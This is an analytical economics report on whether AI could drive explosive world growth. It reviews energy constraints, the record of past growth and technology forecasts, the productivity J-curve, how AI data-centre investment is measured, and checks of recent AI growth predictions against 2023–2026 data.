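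*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds large gaps in AI use among rich countries, both between the United States and Europe and within Europe. The mix of workers and firms explains an important part of these gaps. AI use is also closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage them to use AI. Europe might catch up quickly, because managers can change their habits faster than a country can build a power grid. But if European firms have to encourage their staff again for every new kind of AI, Europe could remain a few years behind throughout the period.

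### Energy

World energy use per unit of output has fallen by 1 to 2 percent a year in recent decades, as machines have become more efficient and economies have shifted towards services. If that continued while output grew 7.6 percent a year, energy use would grow 5.4 to 6.5 percent a year. After 15 years the world would use 2.2 to 2.6 times as much energy as now.

The alternative is to improve energy efficiency much faster. If energy supply grew by only 2 percent a year, each unit of output would have to use 5.2 percent less energy every year, and 55 percent less after 15 years. AI might help by designing better motors, batteries and buildings, but most of the savings would come only as people replaced the old ones.

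Electricity is the harder part, because its use has lately grown about as fast as world output. If both grew 7.6 percent a year, electricity supply would have to triple in 15 years. The increase in the first year would equal about half of what American power stations generate now. By the fifteenth year, the annual increase would equal 21 percent of today's world supply, which is considerably more than all American power stations generate now.

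Growth in knowledge work might need less energy than growth in manufacturing, since a lawyer's advice doesn't take twice the energy when it is worth twice as much. But an economy that invests 44 percent of its output has to build factories, power stations and data centres quickly, which needs large amounts of steel, cement and copper. Energy use per unit of output could then fall more slowly than it has in the past, at least while the construction lasted.

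## How earlier forecasts of growth and of new technologies turned out

Judging whether the world could raise productivity by 4 percent a year, or invest 44 percent of its output, means looking 15 years ahead, and economists forecast growth poorly over much shorter periods. Their five- and ten-year forecasts have usually been somewhat too high and little more accurate than an average of past growth. The best-known predictions that a new technology would lift growth did worse. But forecasters have also missed accelerations, so the lower forecast has not always been the more accurate one.

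### Five years ahead

The IMF forecasts growth up to five years ahead. *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts* (Celasun, Lee and colleagues, 2021) compared its forecasts for 2004 to 2017 with the outcomes. Forecasts made two to five years ahead typically missed by about 1.8 percentage points for advanced economies and about 2 points for poorer ones. These figures are root mean square errors, which give extra weight to large misses. They exclude 2009, when the financial crisis made almost every forecast wrong, so the full record is worse.

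To find out whether the forecasts were worth having, the study compared them with a very lazy rival, each country's average past growth:

$$U=\frac{\sum (y-\hat{y})^2}{\sum (y-\bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y$ is actual growth, $\hat{y}$ is the IMF's forecast and $\bar{y}$ is the average growth known when the IMF made the forecast. A value below 1 means the IMF was more accurate than the average. The IMF's forecasts for the current year easily beat the average in most countries. For three to five years ahead, the median value was only slightly below 1, and the average would have been more accurate in close to half of countries.

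The IMF does better in a different comparison. Kenny and Gehan (2023), in *Scenarios for Future Global Growth to 2050*, cite an estimate that the errors in its five-year forecasts are about 84 percent as large as those from assuming that the last few years' growth will continue. But that rule is easy to beat, because fast growth tends to fade. Together, the two comparisons suggest that much of the skill in a five-year forecast comes from expecting growth to return to the average.

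Growth forecasts also tend to be too high. Celasun and colleagues find that the IMF overestimated growth three to five years ahead by about half a percentage point in the median country, and by more than a full point in a quarter of countries. De Resende (2014), in *An Assessment of IMF Medium-Term Forecasts of GDP Growth*, found the same optimism between 1990 and 2012 in both rich and poor countries. Ho and Mauro (2016), in *Growth—Now and Forever?*, found that the optimism increases with the forecast horizon, and that forecasters often expect countries that have just grown fast to keep doing so. In developing Asia, however, the IMF's forecasts were often too low.

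The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares forecasts for the US Congress, reviews its own record. It forecasts average growth over five years, so good and bad years partly cancel out. CBO (2023) reports a typical error of 1.1 percentage points for forecasts made from 1979 to 2018. Its forecasts were too high by 0.2 points on average, and those of presidents' own forecasters by 0.5 points.

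In February 2023 the CBO expected US growth of 1.9 percent a year and, based on its past errors, estimated a two-thirds chance that growth would fall between 0.6 and 3.1 percent. Growth of 7.6 percent would be nearly five typical errors above that forecast. But those errors come from decades in which no technology raised growth by anything like that much, so we can't use them to estimate how likely such a technology is.

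### Ten years and more

Forecasts for six to ten years ahead also tend to be too extreme. Halperin and Mazlish (2025), in *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon*, studied average forecasts for 89 countries from Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys banks, consultancies and other forecasters. Forecasts that were unusually high for a country tended to be too high, and unusually low ones too low. This tendency was more than twice as strong for forecasts six to ten years ahead as for those five years ahead. When news arrived, forecasters also revised their long-range forecasts too much and their forecasts for the coming year too little.

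Expertise doesn't seem to prevent overly optimistic forecasts. In *Uncertainty in Long-Term Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Morikawa (2019) checked ten-year forecasts that Japanese economists had made in the mid-2000s and found them too high. Academics were less optimistic than forecasters at private institutions, but the upward bias was larger among academics who specialised in macroeconomics and growth. The ten years included a global financial crisis and the 2011 earthquake, so bad luck probably explains part of the result.

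Some forecasters offer several scenarios instead of one number. In 1992 the oil company Shell described two futures for 2020, one in which trade opened up and poor countries caught up quickly, and a gloomy one in which globalisation went into reverse. Even the gloomy scenario had income per person doubling in 30 years in the rich countries, and it had income doubling elsewhere too. Kenny and Gehan calculate that income per person in the rich countries actually rose by 45 percent, or about 1.2 percent a year. Outside the rich countries, it rose by 130 percent in just the 25 years to 2020. Shell's two scenarios were meant to span the possibilities, but both were too hopeful about the rich countries.

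Some long-range forecasts have come close. In 1958 the United Nations predicted a world population of about 6.3 billion in 2000, and the actual figure was 6.1 billion. Population changes slowly and for reasons demographers can mostly foresee, which is not true of productivity.

Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, combined a survey of experts with statistical methods to estimate the uncertainty in long-run growth. Their median forecast is that world output per person will grow by 2.1 percent a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, a wider spread than earlier forecasts implied. At 2.1 percent a year, people would be 6.5 times as rich after 90 years. They would be 2.4 times as rich if growth were one standard deviation lower, and 17 times as rich if it were one standard deviation higher.

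World growth of 7.6 percent a year, or about 6.6 percent per person, is four standard deviations above that median. But the standard deviation is for average growth over 90 years, so it is little help in judging whether a boom could last for 15 of them. If output per person grew by 6.6 percent a year for 15 years and by 2.1 percent for the other 75, the average would be only about 2.8 percent, well within one standard deviation of the median.

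### Predictions of a technological boom

In *The Year 2000* (1967), the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright had a panel of experts assess the list in 2002. The panel judged that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, but about 80 percent of those in computing and communications had.

Kahn and Wiener foresaw the computer age better than most people, but their economic projections were less successful. They expected American output per person to nearly triple between 1965 and 2000; it rose only by a factor of about 2.3. Three years after making these projections, Kahn wrote a book in which he expected Japan's boom to carry it towards the top of the world economy. But Japanese growth slowed sharply in the 1970s, and by Maddison's estimates it averaged only 2.7 percent a year from 1973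 to 2001.

A second wave of optimism came in the late 1990s. Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden wrote in the *Wired* article *The Long Boom* (1997) that the world economy could eventually double every dozen years, which would require growth of about 6 percent a year. It has since grown about 3 percent a year, a rate at which doubling takes 23 years.

Official forecasters were more restrained, but they too extrapolated from the boom. In January 2001 the Congressional Budget Office projected that the American economy would grow about 3 percent a year over the following decade, but it grew less than 2 percent a year.

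The inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts are more relevant to AI, because many founders of AI companies cite him as an influence. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) re-examines a January 2001 essay in which he argued that accelerating technology would let the American economy safely grow by more than 3.5 percent a year. From 2002 to 2024, the economy grew that fast only in 2004 and in 2021, when it was rebounding from the pandemic. He also expected recessions to become shallow and short, but seven years later the country had its deepest recession since the 1930s. Later printings of the essay leave out the growth claim.

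In 2024 Kurzweil argued that growth fell short of his forecast because GDP misses most of the value of free digital services. He valued the time Americans spend on social media at over $1 trillion a year, compared with about $36 billion of advertising revenue that counts in GDP. He is partly right, but the missing value is too small to explain the shortfall. A trillion dollars was about 5 percent of American GDP in 2020. If that value built up over 15 years, counting it would raise growth by about a third of a percentage point a year. Growth averaged a little over 2 percent in this period, so even with the addition it would have been well below the forecast 3.5 percent.

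*The Growth Forecast Puzzle* (Kose, Ohnsorge and Sugawara, 2019) documents a puzzle in professional forecasts for six to ten years ahead, which became more pessimistic during a period of rapid technological change. Even some pessimists turned out to be too optimistic. In 2010, for example, the economist Robert Gordon, who has long argued that today's inventions matter less than electricity or plumbing did, made a deliberately low forecast for American productivity from 2007 to 2027.

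| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | US output per person nearly triples, 1965–2000 | Rose about 2.3-fold |
| Schwartz and Leyden, 1997 | World output could eventually double every 12 years | Pace since then doubles it in about 23 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | US growth above 3.5% a year | Above 3.5% in 2 of 23 years |
| Gordon, 2010 | US business productivity grows 2.05% a year, 2007–2027 | 1.4% a year, 2006–2022 |

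The last prediction comes from Gordon's *Revisiting U.S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century* (2010), and the outcome comes from the CBO. Productivity would have to grow by about 4 percent a year from 2023 to 2027 to reach the average Gordon predicted.

### What steam, electricity and computers added

Even technologies that transformed the economy added less to annual growth than their reputation suggests. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but Nicholas Crafts, in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), estimated that steam added no more than 0.02 percentage points a year to British productivity growth before 1830. He put its contribution at about 0.2 points a year from 1830 to 1850 and at a peak of 0.4 points from 1850 to 1870, after better boilers had made steam power cheap and railways had spread.

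Electricity was faster, but nearly two decades after Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, according to Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Their share reached half around 1920. TFP growth in manufacturing then sped up by about five percentage points in the 1920s, and David attributed roughly half of that to electric motors. Because manufacturing was only about a quarter of the economy, those 2.5 points added about 0.6 points to overall growth.

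*The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, is the standard study of computers' effect on growth. American labour productivity grew about one percentage point a year faster in the second half of the 1990s than in the first. Oliner and Sichel attributed about two-thirds of this acceleration to firms' use of information technology and to faster progress in making computers.

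| Technology | Starting point | Strongest period | Boost to growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | 1850–1870 | 0.4 |
| Electricity, United States | First power stations, 1882 | 1920s | about 0.6 |
| Computers, United States | First commercial computers, 1951 | Late 1990s | about 0.7 |

The figure for steam is its whole contribution, while the other two are increases over the preceding years, so the three are not quite comparable. Even together, they would add less than two percentage points, and world growth would have to rise by 4.6 points to reach 7.6 percent.

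The delays are harder to learn from because their length depends on the starting date chosen. They appear to shrink from about 80 years for steam to 40 or 45 for the others. Counting from the microprocessor in 1971 instead of the first commercial computers cuts the delay for computers to 25 years. A forecaster can therefore get almost any date for AI by changing the starting point.

Economists still disagree about why the computer boom faded after 2004. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) set out the main explanations: computerising offices and shops may have been a one-time gain, newer inventions may matter less than older ones, or good ideas may have become harder to develop.

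### Solow's remark and the J-curve

In 1987, some years before the boom, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists have called this the Solow paradox ever since. Bove applied the remark to AI in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient* (May 2026).

Part of the answer was that computers were still a small share of the equipment firms owned, so even very productive ones couldn't raise total output much. Another part was that official statistics had missed some of the growth. Until 1999, American statisticians treated the software that firms bought as a running cost, like stationery, and left it out of GDP. That year they began counting it as investment and also improved some of their price indexes. Largely because of these changes, their estimate of annual growth from 1992 to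 1998 rose by 0.4 percentage points, according to the CBO.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson generalised this idea as the productivity J-curve. A new technology is of little use until firms have redesigned their work around it and trained people to use it. That effort creates something valuable, but statisticians don't count most of it as output.

Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units of goods, and their employers move five of them to redesigning the business. Measured output falls to 95 with the same number of workers, so productivity seems to have dropped by 5 percent. The five continue the redesign for another year, so output stays at 95 and measured growth is zero. Then they finish and go back to their old jobs, and everyone is 10 percent more productive than at the start. Output jumps from 95 to 110, a rise of almost 16 percent. The statistics first understate productivity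 growth and then overstate it, and a chart of measured productivity looks like the letter J.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) estimated that counting such hidden investment in computers and software would make the level of American TFP in 2017 about 16 percent higher than official figures showed. The difference had accumulated over many years.

The J-curve is hard to use for forecasting because a technology that will transform the economy and one that will prove useless both begin with heavy spending and disappointing productivity. The theory becomes testable only if its supporters say when the upturn should come and how large it should be, as one of them has.

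### A bet on the 2020s

Brynjolfsson bet Gordon that productivity in American private business outside farming would grow by an average of more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The stake is $400, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025), though Brynjolfsson calls it more of a reputational bet. He expected AI to spread through almost every industry, after a delay while firms reorganised. Gordon pointed out that productivity had grown by only 1.1 percent a year in the 2010s, so to win, Brynjolfsson needed that rate to rise by more than 60 percent.

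The required increase in growth may be smaller than it looked. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, puts growth in the 2010s at about 1.5 percent a year for the whole economy. If that is the better guide, growth has to rise by only a fifth.

The early years of the bet are almost useless as evidence. *Here's what US productivity growth looked like before and during the pandemic* (World Economic Forum, 2022) reports that business productivity rose 4.1 percent in 2020, in the middle of a recession. Syverson thinks the pandemic's rise and fall in productivity was probably mostly an illusion, caused in part by changes in who was working. When restaurants and hotels lay off staff, average output per hour rises even if nobody has become more productive, and it falls again when they rehire. Over a full decade the two movements should roughly cancel.

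Brynjolfsson's chances of winning have improved since then. Productivity grew by 2.7 percent in 2024, according to the Labor Department's figures at the time, and Fortune (2026) reports his estimate of about 2.7 percent for 2025. If both figures prove accurate, he will win if productivity grows by an average of about 1.6 percent a year in the other eight years of the decade. As of August 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave him a 66 percent chance (*Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year*), although there were only 14 of them.

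Brynjolfsson wrote in early 2026 that the economy was moving from an "investment phase" to a "harvest phase", but that it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm this. He has a stake in the answer beyond the $400, because he co-founded a firm that advises companies on using AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns against drawing strong conclusions from the recent figures.

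Even if he wins, it won't be clear that today's AI caused the growth. In the post *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Rock, another co-founder of the firm, says that any AI visible in current statistics is probably the machine learning of the 2010s, since generative AI is too young. The threshold is also low. With hours worked growing by about half a percent a year, productivity growth of 1.8 percent would give total American growth of about 2.3 percent, so Gordon could lose by a wide margin while growth stayed far below 7.6 percent.

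### Accelerations that forecasters missed

Optimistic forecasts have done worse so far, but economists have also failed to predict fast growth. In 1938 Alvin Hansen, a leading American economist, argued that rich economies faced lasting stagnation because population growth was slowing and no great new industries were in sight. In 1943 Paul Samuelson warned that the end of the war could bring more unemployment than any economy had ever faced. In the quarter-century after the war, the world economy grew faster than in any other such period.

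China's economy grew faster than its government had planned. In the early 1980s the country's leaders set out to quadruple output by 2000, which required growth of 7.2 percent a year. By the official figures, which are higher than Maddison's, output grew by almost 10 percent a year and reached the target in 1995.

The best-documented errors in growth forecasts are those for the United States. The Congressional Budget Office identifies three times since the Second World War when a shift in the trend of labour productivity contributed to such errors.

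| Period | Growth in US labour productivity, % a year | Forecasters' mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 2.8 | – |
| 1974–1996 | 1.5 | Expected the old pace to continue |
| 1997–2005 | just over 3 | Too low for the first several years |
| 2006–2022 | 1.4 | Did not foresee the slowdown |

In the 1970s and again in the late 1990s, forecasters kept projecting a trend that had already ended. The CBO explains that the causes of such shifts, like new technology and changes in investment, become easy to identify only several years later. An AI boom that added a percentage point or so to growth could therefore be well under way before economists agreed that it had begun, though a rise of 4.6 points would be much harder to overlook.

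These cases limit how much we can conclude from the failed boom forecasts. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating chances from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the results so far. Even if Kahn and Wiener, *The Long Boom* and Kurzweil were a fair sample of boom forecasts, their three failures would give the next forecast a one-in-five chance of being right. After ten failures, the chance would be one in twelve.

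These three forecasts aren't a fair sample. People remember them, like Hansen's, because they were bold and wrong, and all three relied heavily on the same technology, computers, which always left most of the work to people. Anyone who expects AI to spread and help workers much as computers did should take the boosts of less than one percentage point a year seriously as a forecast. But the failed forecasts and the measured gains from steam, electricity and computers didn't test the case for explosive growth, because it depends on machines that replace workers in nearly every task, including research.

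## How forecasts of growth from AI have fared since 2023

Nearly all forecasts of AI's effect on growth were made after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and most cover a decade or more, so it is too early to judge most of them. Where results can already be checked, forecasters mostly underestimated how much would be invested in AI and how much it would be used. The boldest predictions of growth by 2027 look likely to be wrong.

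### What the economy has done

World growth has not sped up. At market exchange rates it was 2.8 or 2.9 percent in each year from 2023 to 2025, and the World Bank expects 2.5 percent for 2026. The American economy grew by just under 3 percent in both 2023 and 2024, and by 2.1 percent in 2025, according to the IMF's April report. The IMF's latest forecast for the United States is 2.3 percent in both 2026 and 2027 (Kurtenbach 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*).

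American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent between July and September 2026, according to *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts. An annual rate is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so output rose by about 1.1 percent in those three months. Growth was much slower in the preceding quarters. It was 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025, partly because of a government shutdown, as Brown (2026) shows in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. It was 2.5 and 2.2 percent in the first two quarters of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). Over the four quarters, the economy grew by about 2.3 percent. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP,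 “Core GDP”*, reports an early estimate of 2.9 percent for the last quarter of 2026.

BEA still revises these numbers a lot after publishing them. In September it raised its figure for second-quarter growth by 0.7 points. It first put third-quarter growth at 3.4 percent, then raised that by 0.9 points a month later. In several of the cautious forecasts, AI adds less to annual growth than either revision did to the quarterly figures.

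Productivity looks stronger than GDP. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts growth in output per hour at American businesses outside farming at 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter. The Bureau had first estimated 2.1 percent, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. That is a clear improvement on a weak period, but it only brings growth back to about its average since 1947, 2.2 percent.

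It is also unclear whether AI caused the improvement, since three of those years came before ChatGPT. The IMF wrote in April that AI "may not be the major force behind stronger productivity growth yet", and expected the strong growth to fade. Its October report was little different. The Chinese financial newspaper 中国证券报 reported in *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026) that the IMF found AI can greatly speed up particular tasks but has had a limited effect on economy-wide data.

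### How much of American growth is data centres?

AI's effect through investment is easier to see, but economists' estimates of it differ widely. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated in September 2025 that investment in computers, related equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American growth in the first half of that year. In early 2026 Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said that AI investment had added practically nothing to American growth in 2025.

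Most of the disagreement comes from how each treats imports. Statisticians add up GDP from spending:

$$\text{GDP} = C + I + G + X - M$$

Here $C$ is consumer spending, $I$ investment, $G$ government spending on goods and services, $X$ exports and $M$ imports. When an American company buys a server made in Taiwan, $I$ rises by the price of the server and so does $M$. The two cancel, as they should, because the server was not produced in the United States. Furman's figure includes only the rise in $I$.

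Suppose American GDP is $30 trillion and grows by 2.5 percent, or $750 billion. In the same year, spending on AI infrastructure rises by $300 billion, of which $200 billion goes to imported chips and servers.

| | Billion dollars | Points of growth | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra AI spending | 300 | 1.0 | 40% |
| Extra imports of equipment | −200 | −0.7 | – |
| Extra American output | 100 | 0.3 | 13% |

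Both percentages correctly measure something, but only the lower one measures how much AI investment added to American output. If all the extra spending had gone on imports, that figure would have been zero. Hatzius believes something close to this happened in 2025.

The official data for 2025 and 2026 fit this account. The IMF found that American spending on technology kept growing strongly at the end of 2025, but a large share of it went to imports, which offset the effect on GDP. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), a post by the economist James Hamilton, describes the same pattern in the third quarter of 2026, when imports offset much of the large contribution that very strong AI investment made to growth. Purchases by American consumers and firms rose at an annual rate of 5.8 percent that quarter, while GDP grew at 4.3 percent.

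An IMF simulation suggests that roughly half of the extra investment spending ends up as American output after imports. In the simulation, AI proves more productive than expected, which leaves American investment 2 to 4 percent higher in 2026 and 2027. Investment is about a fifth of GDP, so the extra spending equals 0.4 to 0.8 percent of GDP, but GDP rises by only 0.2 percent in the first year and 0.5 percent in the second.

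Even the net figure doesn't show how fast the economy would have grown without AI. Some of the electricians now wiring data centres would otherwise have worked on other projects, and heavy borrowing by AI companies may have made houses more expensive to build. But rising share prices have also made many Americans richer and more willing to spend. The national accounts don't measure these effects, so anyone who wants to know AI's full effect on demand has to estimate them.

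The argument about imports does not apply to the world as a whole, because Taiwan or South Korea adds as an export what the United States subtracts as an import. The whole $300 billion in the example therefore counts, and adds about a quarter of a point to world growth. Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026) reports that four exporters, South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand, beat the IMF's growth forecasts for the first quarter of 2026 by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while the rest of the world fell short by 0.3. South Korea grew at an annual rate of 7.5 percent, when the IMF had projected 1.8.

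AI has already produced growth of about 7.6 percent in one rich country, but only for one quarter and by selling chips to other countries. The world as a whole can't grow by exporting. Lawder (2026) reports in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* that AI investment is only offsetting the effect of expensive energy on the world economy, which makes 2026 an ordinary year for growth instead of a poor one.

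### Which forecasts have come due

The table below starts with forecasts that can already be checked against recent data and ends with those whose dates have not yet arrived. Three entries come from people close to the AI industry. One is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. The other two are predictions by Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla. The Goldman Sachs and Penn Wharton assumptions come from Cunningham's collection.

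| Date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Goldman Sachs: US investment in AI may approach 1% of GDP | 2030 | Passed in 2025 | Too low |
| September 2025 | Penn Wharton: 40–50% of workers use AI by the end of its first decade | Early 2030s | 40–45% in 2026 | Too slow |
| April 2026 | IMF: South Korea grows at a 1.8% annual rate | First quarter of 2026 | 7.5% | Far too low |
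| December 2025 | Musk: double-digit US growth within 12 to 18 months | June 2027 | Best quarter 4.3% | Very likely to fail |
| 2025 | GATE's default settings: world growth of 23% | 2027 | OECD forecasts 3.3% | Very likely to fail |
| September 2026 | Musk: US growth of about 4% | 2027 | Federal Reserve forecasts 2.4% | Not due, unlikely |
| March 2023 | Goldman Sachs: AI adds almost 1.5 points a year to US productivity growth | Ten years after wide adoption | Growth is 0.9 points above its 2007–2019 pace | Too early |
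| April 2024 | Acemoglu: AI raises US TFP by at most 0.71% | 2034 | Too small to see in official data | Too early |
| June 2024 | Aghion and Bunel: AI adds 0.8 to 1.3 points a year to productivity growth | 2034 | Growth has risen by about the lower figure, cause unknown | Too early |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: AI and robots transform the economy | From 2028 | – | Not due |

The forecast for investment was the first to prove wrong. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta alone spent roughly $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, or about 1.3 percent of American GDP. Some of that was spent abroad or on warehouses, but spending has kept rising. Adrian and Gourinchas (2026) found in *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* that investment in information technology was already at its highest share of American output since 2001.

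Penn Wharton's assumption about workers also failed. The quarterly survey by Bick et al. found that use of AI had reached the expected range within a year. But this doesn't invalidate Penn Wharton's forecast for output, because many workers who use AI do so for only a few minutes a day.

### Goldman Sachs against Acemoglu

Goldman Sachs expected AI to add about 20 times as much to annual productivity growth as Acemoglu did, though the comparison is loose because Goldman forecast output per hour and Acemoglu forecast total factor productivity. If Goldman is right, American output per hour will be about 16 percent higher after ten years than it would have been without AI. Acemoglu expected AI to raise GDP by 1 to 1.5 percent over the same period. Even though the forecasts are so far apart, it is still hard to tell which is closer to being right.

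If AI had been adding the full 1.5 points to annual productivity growth since 2024, on top of the 1.5 percent of the 2010s, productivity would now be growing by about 3 percent a year. It is growing by 2.4 percent. But the boost may not have fully started, because Goldman's forecast covers the ten years after businesses widely adopt AI. Goldman noted that past productivity booms began when about half of businesses had adopted the technology, and the Census Bureau finds that a quarter of American firms use AI. If that share keeps rising by seven or eight points a year, it will reach half around the start of 2030, and the ten years in Goldman's forecast will end in about 2040.

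That makes the forecast hard to refute. In June 2026 Hatzius still expected AI to add about 1.5 points a year to productivity growth over a ten-year transition, according to The National's *Goldman's chief economist optimistic about AI impact on growth*. But Goldman has raised its long-term forecast for GDP growth by only half that much, from 1.75 percent before the pandemic to 2.5 percent. The new forecast is still far below 7.6 percent.

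Acemoglu, by contrast, forecasts an effect too small for official statistics to detect. It is 0.07 points a year, and BEA revises its data by ten times that much from one month to the next. Even if he is exactly right, the statistics can only be used to rule out a much larger effect.

Surveys of workers offer a better test, because they measure his inputs directly. He assumed that over ten years firms would use AI in 4.6 percent of the economy and save 27 percent of labour costs there. In August 2026 American workers reported using AI for work that would otherwise have taken 7.4 percent of their hours, and it cut the time needed by about 28 percent. His estimate of the saving has held up well, but less than halfway through the ten years, he looks to have underestimated how much work people would use AI for.

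If those reports are accurate, AI is saving 2.1 percent of work hours. Since labour makes up 57 percent of costs, that cuts costs by 1.2 percent, already well above the 0.71 percent that Acemoglu allowed for the whole decade. But the saved time raises productivity only if people use it to produce more, and nine in ten executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect on their firm's productivity. Korinek and colleagues also estimate that only 1.4 percent of work is done with AI, which would put the economy roughly on track to match Acemoglu's forecast. His total could still prove right, though it no longer looks like the cautious upper limit he intended.

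The newest forecasts have dealt with such surprises by expecting AI's effects sooner, according to the MIT Stone Center's comparison. In Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario for 2030, AI affects about as many tasks as Acemoglu assumed, and people use it for about the same share of those tasks. This scenario, from 2026, therefore reaches in six years what he expected in ten.

Goldman's assumptions about what AI can do have held up less well than either total. It assumed that AI could do tasks up to the fourth of seven levels of difficulty, and it left out physical work. AI systems now solve research problems in mathematics that specialists had failed to solve for decades, and any reasonable scale would place those problems above the middle. Raising the limit on difficulty would raise Goldman's forecast, unless its assumptions about adoption were also too optimistic.

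### Musk's 4 percent and *AI 2027*

On September 19, 2026, The News International's *Elon Musk’s 2027 AI forecast* (2026) reported Musk's prediction that AI could "double US GDP growth to 4% next year", or perhaps raise it further. He didn't explain how he arrived at this. Federal Reserve officials' median forecast, published three days earlier, was 2.4 percent, with individual forecasts from 2 to 2.9 percent.

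The strong third quarter has made the prediction look less outlandish, but a single good quarter has little effect on annual growth, which compares average output in one year with average output in the year before. If the economy grows at a 2.9 percent rate at the end of 2026, it will have to grow at about 4.5 percent in every quarter of 2027, slightly faster than in the third quarter of 2026, for growth in the year as a whole to reach 4 percent. Apart from the rebound of 2021, annual growth in the United States last reached 4 percent in 2000.

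It is also much lower than Musk's earlier predictions. In December 2025 he predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months and suggested triple-digit growth might be possible in about five years. The shorter of those deadlines has almost arrived. In September he also guessed that AI could enlarge the world economy by 20 to 30 percent, but he gave no date, so nobody can check that forecast.

Even if Musk is right about 2027, the world economy would still grow far more slowly than 7.6 percent a year, because an extra 1.6 percentage points of American growth would add only about 0.4 points to world growth.

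The scenario *AI 2027* describes in detail how AI might develop and treats growth mostly as a consequence. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027, and an economic boom begins in 2028 as governments let AI systems direct the building of factories and robots. Its nearest economic prediction is a 30 percent rise in the stock market during 2026, which is a poor guide to output.

Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025. Progress on quantitative measures had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The grades cover AI and the AI industry but not GDP, which could not be graded. If the whole scenario continued at 65 percent of the predicted pace, events due at the start of 2028 would happen around the middle of 2029. That delay is small compared with the disagreement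 over whether such AI would make the economy boom at all.

### Nordhaus's tests

The explosive view can also be tested before its deadlines arrive. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, identified signs that an economy would show on its way to a growth explosion, then looked for them in American data.

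His argument depends on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs. If they do so easily, firms spend a growing share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper, and the growth rate of the whole economy moves towards the very fast growth rate of computing. If they do so poorly, that share shrinks and computing matters less and less, as in the argument about weak links. Signs of an approaching explosion in growth should therefore appear years in advance. Capital should earn a rising share of income, information technology should make up more of the capital stock, and productivity and wages should grow faster and faster.

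Nordhaus found that most of his tests failed. Two passed, those for capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital, but both shares were changing so slowly that, on his extrapolations, an explosion was about a century or more away. His data ended before the AI boom, but four of the tests can be roughly repeated with newer figures.

| Sign of an approaching explosion | Nordhaus's result | Latest US data |
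|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | No | 2.3% a year since 2019, near the average since 1947 |
| Wage growth speeds up | No | Hourly pay after inflation up 0.7% in a year |
| Capital earns a rising share of income | Yes, slowly | Workers' share is 52.7%, the lowest since 1947 |
| Information technology makes up more of the capital stock | Yes, slowly | Investment in it is at its highest share of output since 2001 |

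The same two tests pass again, somewhat more convincingly. The most interesting result is the fall in the share going to workers, which is what one would expect if machines were taking over work. But it may instead have fallen because firms are charging more than their costs justify. BLS reports that profits per unit of output at nonfinancial companies rose by 18.7 percent over the year. Workers' share also falls whenever productivity rises faster than pay, and it may recover. Even if it fell by half a percentage point a year, it would take about 40 years to reach 32 percent, the level at which growth starts to accelerate by itself in the simple calculation based on Erdil and Besiroglu's numbers.

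Investment in information technology has only returned to its level during the dot-com boom, and Jones and Tonetti found that computers now account for a smaller share of business income than they did then.

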